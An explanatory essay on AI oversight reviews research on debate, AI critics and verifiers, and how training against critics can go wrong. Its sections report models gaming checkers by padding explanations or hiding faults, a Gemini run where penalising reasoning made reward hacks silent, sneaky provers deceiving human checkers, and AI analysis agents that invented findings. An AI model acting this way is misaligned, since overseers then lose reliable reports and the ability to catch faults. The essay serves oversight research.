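In a 2024 study, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was stronger. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate again did better than a single adviser, but when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it was not consistently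 better than letting the judge answer alone. Some of the improvement in Khan's study may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages the judge could not see.

The comparison with an adviser also favours debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the researchers in these studies told the adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusted the adviser would be right only half the time, although a real AI might be right far more often.

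Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this handicap. An AI wrote its own solution to a programming or logic problem and then defended it to a weaker judge. In the debate version, a critic also told the judge whether it agreed with the solution, and why. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, on a score that weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally.

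| Model that defends and criticises | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points (7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

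Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from endorsing wrong solutions. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those pairs also checked solutions much less often after the critic had spoken, and summarised its disagreement as testimony when they could have tested it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But before relying on a debate, an overseer could measure whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge still checks solutions after hearing the critic.

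Judges who saw only the solution and the first critique did about as well as those who also read the replies. This is good news for anyone who wants oversight that takes less work, but it lends little support to the theory of debate, which relies on the replies to let a weak judge settle a hard question.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people, as well as AI judges, on questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". Each question offered a true statement and a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again after it. About half the people began with a false belief about the general topic.

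| Judge | What the judge read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

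Debate clearly helped people, while a single adviser did not. But the debate mostly undid a false belief and left the judges only slightly better than chance. The percentages in the first row are consistent with a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards, while guessing would have got about 46 right. An overseer could do better by relying on confident judges. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debates in groups, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they gave only about 28% of the verdicts.

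Debate improved the AI judges' accuracy less consistently. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debate. When they gave it a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. Debate seems to have strengthened whichever belief this model started with.

Putting several AI judges on a panel did not solve the problem. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. So minority judges were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one only when the panel mixed models.

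### When people already know the AI's answer

In these debates, the judge doesn't know which side the AI would take on its own. An overseer usually does, because the AI has already given its answer, and she may also know that the AI is right most of the time.

She could simply accept everything the AI tells her. If a share *p* of its answers to yes-or-no questions are right, this makes her right with probability *p*. Now suppose she reviews each answer, wrongly overturning a share *a* of the right ones and correcting a share *b* of the wrong ones. Her accuracy becomes p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b, which is an improvement only if

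(1 − p)b > pa.

If an AI is right 75% of the time, a reviewer improves on its accuracy only if she corrects wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which she overturns right ones. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the first rate must be more than 49 times the second.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people judge GPT-4's answers. They chose questions on which the model was right 75% of the time and told 192 participants that it was right mostly but not always. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading these arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online, half of them with the model's advice on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including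 the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people who talked to an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. The apparent teamwork may have come largely from people answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That would work less well with newer models, because people know fewer things that the models don't.

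The largest of these studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found the same tendency in tasks much closer to real oversight. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI was lying or whether an agent's plan was safe. Without help, groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so someone who could always tell which of the two to believe would have been right on 78%.

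The researchers then gave people help from the AI. One method showed them the model's three best answers in random order, each with a short reason. On the questions Sonnet had got wrong when answering alone, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the questions it had got right. Sonnet was wrong on about a third of the questions, so the loss lowered the groups' overall accuracy by 5.6 points and the gain raised it by 4.8. Their overall accuracy therefore barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, even though they lost nearly half of the corrections that made them useful as overseers.

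A second method, in which Gemini split each task into parts and left the uncertain ones to people, had a similar effect. Accuracy on the cases Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, although total accuracy rose slightly. Gemini filled in most of the parts itself, including 96% of them on one set of questions. Some of the losses directly affected safety, as people judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly when working alone, 81.2% with the first method and 84.9% with the second.

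Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the fall. Like Amoei and colleagues, they suggest asking for a person's own judgement first. They also suggest showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict. An overseer could use a critic this way, by asking it where to look and what to compare, but not for its opinion of the output.

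People might learn to discount a bad adviser, but only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI. When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, an AI that had always argued for the truth persuaded people 67% of the time, and one that had always argued for falsehoods persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which the researchers do not regard as a real difference. An overseer who needs a critic because she cannot check the output herself usually gets no such feedback.

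The same study bears on Irving and colleagues' hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Arguing for the truth gave the AI an advantage only when people were already confident of their answer. When people were unsure, as they would be on the questions debate is supposed to settle, true and false claims were about equally persuasive. But the AI had no opponent in these conversations, and a debater who could expose the falsehood might still have given the truth an advantage.

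Telling people to check more does not help much either. In a study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people worked with a coding agent whose programs were sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes faulty in ways the available tests did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden ones, while feeling confident that they had looked. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault. Others saw evidence of the fault but misread it, so even a good counterexample may need a judge who can interpret it.

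### Who checks the critic

If people are unreliable judges of criticism, the overseer may ask another AI to check the critic, but then she needs a reason to trust that AI too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, faced this problem in the summer of 2026 when it investigated misconduct by a large number of OpenAI's agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often directed other agents and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators list this among the limitations: "We heavily delegated our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents."

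The investigators had good reason to worry about the analysis agents' work. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators tried to check samples by hand, but they could hardly interpret a passage without reading a great deal of the surrounding text.

Adding a second checker did not always help either. One analysis agent summarised a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators thought the summary made the act sound too mild, but a second agent they asked to review the episode suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious. METR also could not rule out that its analysis agents had lied, especially as some of the agents under investigation were copies of the same model. The investigators believed a reasonable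 person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody could have read all the transcripts in the time available.

The measured rates of false objections also depend on AI judgements. In the experiment by Zubeldia and colleagues, AIs planted the errors, and other AIs decided whether each reviewer had found them. To decide which mathematical objections were false, the researchers used a module from Skepthical, their own system and one of the twelve reviewers being tested. The three AIs that matched reviews to planted errors agreed unanimously in 93.5% of cases, but they could still share a mistake. The researchers compared the procedure with a human's judgement on one paper.

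Popper did not think such a chain has a natural end. He compared science to a building on piles in a swamp, whose builders stop driving the piles deeper when they think them firm enough to carry the structure "at least for the time being". An overseer may stop checking in the same way, but an AI's verdict is only as reliable as that AI's verdicts usually are, so it matters what she relies on when she stops. In Chandra and colleagues' study, the chain ended with experts correcting calculations they had thought were finished. METR's investigators could also read the original record, but only a small number of passages, which their analysis agents had helped to select.

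## What happens when outputs are trained to pass criticism

A critic's past accuracy predicts its future accuracy only if the outputs it judges stay much the same. Those outputs change when developers use the critic's verdicts to train the AI that produces them. Outside mathematics and programming, few exact checks exist, so developers often use another model's assessment of an answer as the training reward.

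### Rescuing a theory and rescuing a program

Popper worried about a similar problem in how people defend theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought Marxism began as a science because it made predictions that could fail. When they did fail, its supporters added ad hoc hypotheses, assumptions whose only purpose was to make the theory fit the facts. Popper called the result "reinforced dogmatism". To prevent this, he wanted investigators to agree before a test which observations would refute the theory.

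Suppose a critic reports that program A counts two days from 28 February to 1 March 1900. A programmer could add the rule for century years, which would also change the program's results for years such as 1800 and 2100, and a tester can check those. Or the programmer could add a line that returns one day for that pair of dates. This answers the objection, but the program still gives the wrong answer when the count starts from 27 February.

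Training can produce either kind of change even if nobody wants to save the program, because it adjusts the model in whichever direction earns more reward. The comparison with Popper's Marxists also fails because they fitted their theory to the facts that had contradicted it, while training fits a model to the critic's claims about the facts. If the critic caught every fault and never objected falsely, a model could reliably pass its criticism only by giving correct outputs.

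Popper disliked ad hoc rescues because they reduce what a theory claims about the world, and a trained model can also escape criticism by claiming less. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says that a proof checker "cannot be flattered". But *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that a model can still give the checker a weak specification that is easy to meet. The overseer can prevent this by writing the specification herself.

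### Why the critic's record goes out of date

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A common method compares several attempts at the same task. The push that each attempt receives depends on

score − average score of the group.

Suppose a model writes eight programs that handle dates. Five are correct, two have faults that the critic finds, and one has a fault that the critic misses. The critic gives 1 to each program that passes and 0 to each that fails, so the average score is 0.75. The program with the hidden fault scores 0.25 above the average, as do the five correct ones, so training reinforces all six equally.

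The effect on a larger batch depends on what the model learns to write in place of the programs that failed. Take 1,000 programs, 800 of them correct, and a critic that catches 70% of the faulty ones and never objects to a correct one. Suppose training eliminates 130 of the 140 faulty programs the critic can catch. The model may have learned to write correct programs in their place, or programs with faults that the critic misses.

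| | Before training | All 130 become correct | 90 become correct, 40 get hidden faults | All 130 get hidden faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 800 | 930 | 890 | 800 |
| Faulty, and the critic objects | 140 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Faulty, but the critic finds nothing | 60 | 60 | 100 | 190 |
| Programs that pass | 860 | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| Share of faulty programs caught | 70% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
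| Share of passing programs that are correct | 93% | 94% | 90% | 81% |

The detection rate falls sharply even when training works perfectly, because the remaining faults are mostly ones the critic could never detect. An overseer who still believed the old figure of 70% would infer from ten rejections that about fourteen programs were faulty and only about four of them passed. She would conclude that 99.6% of the passing programs are correct. The real figure is between 81% and 94%, and she can't narrow it down from the critic's reports, since 990 programs pass in all three cases.

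Which column comes closest probably depends on which change is easier for the model to learn. If the model can already write a correct program often, rewarding it for passing will make it write correct programs more often. If the task is beyond it, hiding the fault may be the only way to pass. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring such pressures by identifying which of them make a given trait more common during training.

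### An experiment with an exact standard

It is usually hard to tell how far a critic's score has drifted from the truth, because nobody can compute the truth for every output. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where they could. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the tool it wants to use, the user's role and any earlier violations. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to work out exactly which features determine each decision.

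A small language model had to explain the decisions by citing the features responsible. Its true score was high if it cited the features that mattered and left out the rest. The researchers trained it for 150 steps with various flawed checkers and also recorded its true score. Before training, they measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

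| What the checker rewards | How often it prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The true score itself | never | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| The true score, with an AI reading which features the explanation cites | 9% | 0.865 |
| Citing the features that matter, with no penalty for extra ones | 13% | 0.692 |
| Citing features that are together enough to settle the decision | 21% | 0.667 and 0.639 |
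| Stating the right decision, whatever the reasons | 50% | 0.714 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when the checker tested only whether the cited features were enough. In the first of the two runs, the checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. Popper's idea of content explains why padding works. A claim that certain features settle a decision rules out any case where those features stay the same and the decision changes. Each extra feature leaves fewer such cases, and a claim that cites all ten features cannot be false.

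The checker that checked only the decision failed differently. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps every attempt got the same score and the model learned nothing from those steps.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that, for the same amount of misranking, checkers that scored too generously did more damage than checkers that scored too harshly. A generous checker rewards some bad behavior that the model can learn, while a harsh one mostly fails to reward good attempts. An AI critic that misses faults is generous in this sense.

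When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, the padding checker did harm in all ten runs, clearly so in seven. The loss was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and they could not explain why. None of the models was large. The good result for the AI judge comes from a single run, in which it only had to identify which features an explanation cited. Asking an AI whether an answer is good leaves far more room for error.

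### A penalty that taught silence

In one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

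If those signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of the run there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. The penalty applied to the model's reasoning rather than to an answer under review, which probably made the problem worse. A model can leave a plan out of its reasoning and still carry it out, but a faulty answer must contain the fault or lack something it should have. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the reward, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. Dragan and Popa use the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write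 in their reasoning.

### Training the critic as well

In all these cases, the model changed and the critic stayed the same. Developers can also train the critic on the faults the model has learned to hide.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether they were correct. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round the researchers trained the verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

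The verifiers became harder to fool, even by kinds of attack that were not in their training. People checking solutions under time pressure got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, which suggests that an argument a small model can follow is also easier for people to follow. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the training also made that prover better at deceiving people. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

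The method depends on knowing the right answer to every problem, as the researchers did. They set the rewards so that the helpful prover always earned more for a correct solution than for a wrong one, however convincing. An overseer who needs a critic because she doesn't know the answers cannot set rewards that way.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek partly removed this dependence. Their model writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which proof-checking software cannot verify. They first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. It had to list a proof's faults and predict the score, but it could earn full reward by correctly predicting a low score and inventing a fault to justify it. They therefore trained a second critic, a "meta-verifier", to judge whether the alleged faults existed and justified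 the score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted scores. But training had rewarded the verifier for high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the rise may be the effect that the table of date programs illustrates.

The proof-writing model had to criticise its own proofs too. For output in the required format, its reward was

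R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m,

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the score the model gave itself, and *m* is the meta-verifier's rating of its self-criticism. A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets 0. If it admits the fault and describes it well, it gets 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. This gives the model a reason to look for its own mistakes, but a proof with a fault that the verifier misses can also earn 1.

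The verifier needed new examples to keep up with the improving author, and scoring them by hand became slow. Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check the objections. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no examination produced a valid objection, the proof received a 1. This procedure replaced human scoring entirely in the last two rounds of training.

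Popper would have objected to that second rule, which labels a proof correct because no fault was found in it and then uses that label to train the next verifier. If a proof has a fault that the verifier never detects, the next verifier will learn to accept that proof. Shao and colleagues say the automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks, so this cannot have happened very often among the proofs they checked.

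The final results are better evidence, because human experts graded them. The model kept revising a proof until it passed 64 separate examinations or ran out of attempts. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90, and fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The complete solutions had passed all 64 examinations, and where the model fell short, it could usually identify what was wrong. For competition problems, passing this critic's examinations was a good sign of correctness even after training against it. Experts could recognise a bad proof because they had set and solved the problems beforehand, but recognising one may be much harder on an open question.

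Later work has found other ways for joint training to go wrong. *V1* (2026) trains a single model both to write programs and to score them, which improved its programs more than ordinary training did. But unless the reward rules it out, the scorer learns to give every program 0.5, a score that is never badly wrong. And if the scorer is trained on pairs of wrong programs, the writer may start to produce empty ones because they are easy to judge. *ProofVerifier* (2026) focuses on the critic's training data. It collects correct and incorrect proofs from many kinds of problem, several methods and different models, and people audit the process. A critic trained on mistakes from so many sources should be less likely to fall behind any one model as that model improves.

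### Certifying an answer and learning to give it

Debate seems more promising in theory than in these experiments, because the correct side wins if both sides argue perfectly. But developers want to use debate for training, and an AI in training has not yet learned how to debate. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a protocol can be capable of certifying every right answer without leading a model to learn any of them.

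In the model, one AI proposes an answer, the other responds, and a judge announces who won. The two AIs don't know in advance which arguments will persuade the judge, and nobody tells them the true answer, so they can learn only from the verdicts.

One of their proofs uses an example in which the question is always the same. Suppose it is whether 1900 was a leap year. The proposer answers yes or no and cites one of two books. The judge can read only one of them. If the proposer cites that book, the judge gives the correct verdict, whatever the responder says. If the proposer cites the other book, the judge believes the responder. Neither AI knows which book the judge can read. The proposer starts with a random answer and a random book, keeps them as long as it wins, and tries another combination after a loss.

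Debate can certify the truth here, because a proposer with the right answer and the readable book always wins. But if the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the unreadable book, and the responder agrees, the judge believes the responder and the proposer wins. The proposer then gives the same wrong answer forever. The chance of starting this way is one in four, so on average the proposer is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds, even though it can expect to lose no more than 1.5 debates.

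The usual measure of a debater doesn't rule out a responder that always agrees, even though such a responder looks useless. The measure is the number of debates a responder loses in the worst case, where the proposer has the right answer and the readable book from the start, so every responder loses every time. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that a responder could have avoided. A responder that does well by this measure contradicts the proposer, and the proposer is then wrong in at most 1.5 rounds on average, however long the training lasts.

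The example shows that an AI which has stopped losing debates may only have stopped facing good objections. It doesn't predict that real training will fail this way, since in practice developers would reward a critic for winning debates, which would give it some reason to object. In another of the paper's examples, two opponents who both minimise avoidable losses can still reach the wrong answer half the time, while two AIs that cooperate make at most one mistake.

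Errors by the judge make learning harder still. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, if 5% of the labels are wrong, a good method's error rate can approach 5%. Lechner and colleagues prove that errors can do much more harm when learning from debates. For one class of problems, if the judge never errs, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face. If the judge errs on an average of 100 rounds out of 300 or more, the debaters can be forced into at least 150 mistakes. These are constructed worst cases, and nobody knows how close real training comes to them, but human judges of debates have erred far more than 5% of the time.

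### Critics kept out of training

A developer can keep some critics out of training and use them only to test the result. Suppose one such critic catches half of the faults that the first critic misses. Among the 990 date programs that pass the first critic, it will object to about 30 if training made all 130 programs correct, 50 if training hid some of the faults, and 95 if it hid them all. The first critic's reports were the same in all three cases. The second critic needs to actually differ from the first, because a model that has learned to get past one critic will probably get past a similar one too.

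The overseer can also have people examine a random sample of the outputs that passed. If she believed that 99.6% of them were correct, she would expect at most one faulty program in a sample of 100, and finding six, ten or nineteen would show her that her estimate was too high. This is slow, but it needs no assumptions about any critic. She should measure detection rates on outputs from the current model, since rates measured before training apply to faults that the model may no longer produce.

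Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing the critic before training by giving it pairs of outputs whose true quality is known and counting how often it prefers the worse one. In their experiments, this test predicted fairly well what kind of failure would follow. They also advise developers to choose a harsh critic over a generous one if those are the options.

Popper advised fixing the criteria of refutation beforehand, which stops a developer from excusing a bad result afterwards. But if the same tests also supply the reward, the model can learn to pass those tests and little else, so the developer also has to write fresh tests to apply the criteria. Even a fresh test is no longer independent once it has been used to choose a model. If a developer trains twenty versions and releases the one that a held-out critic scores highest, someone else will have to check that model.
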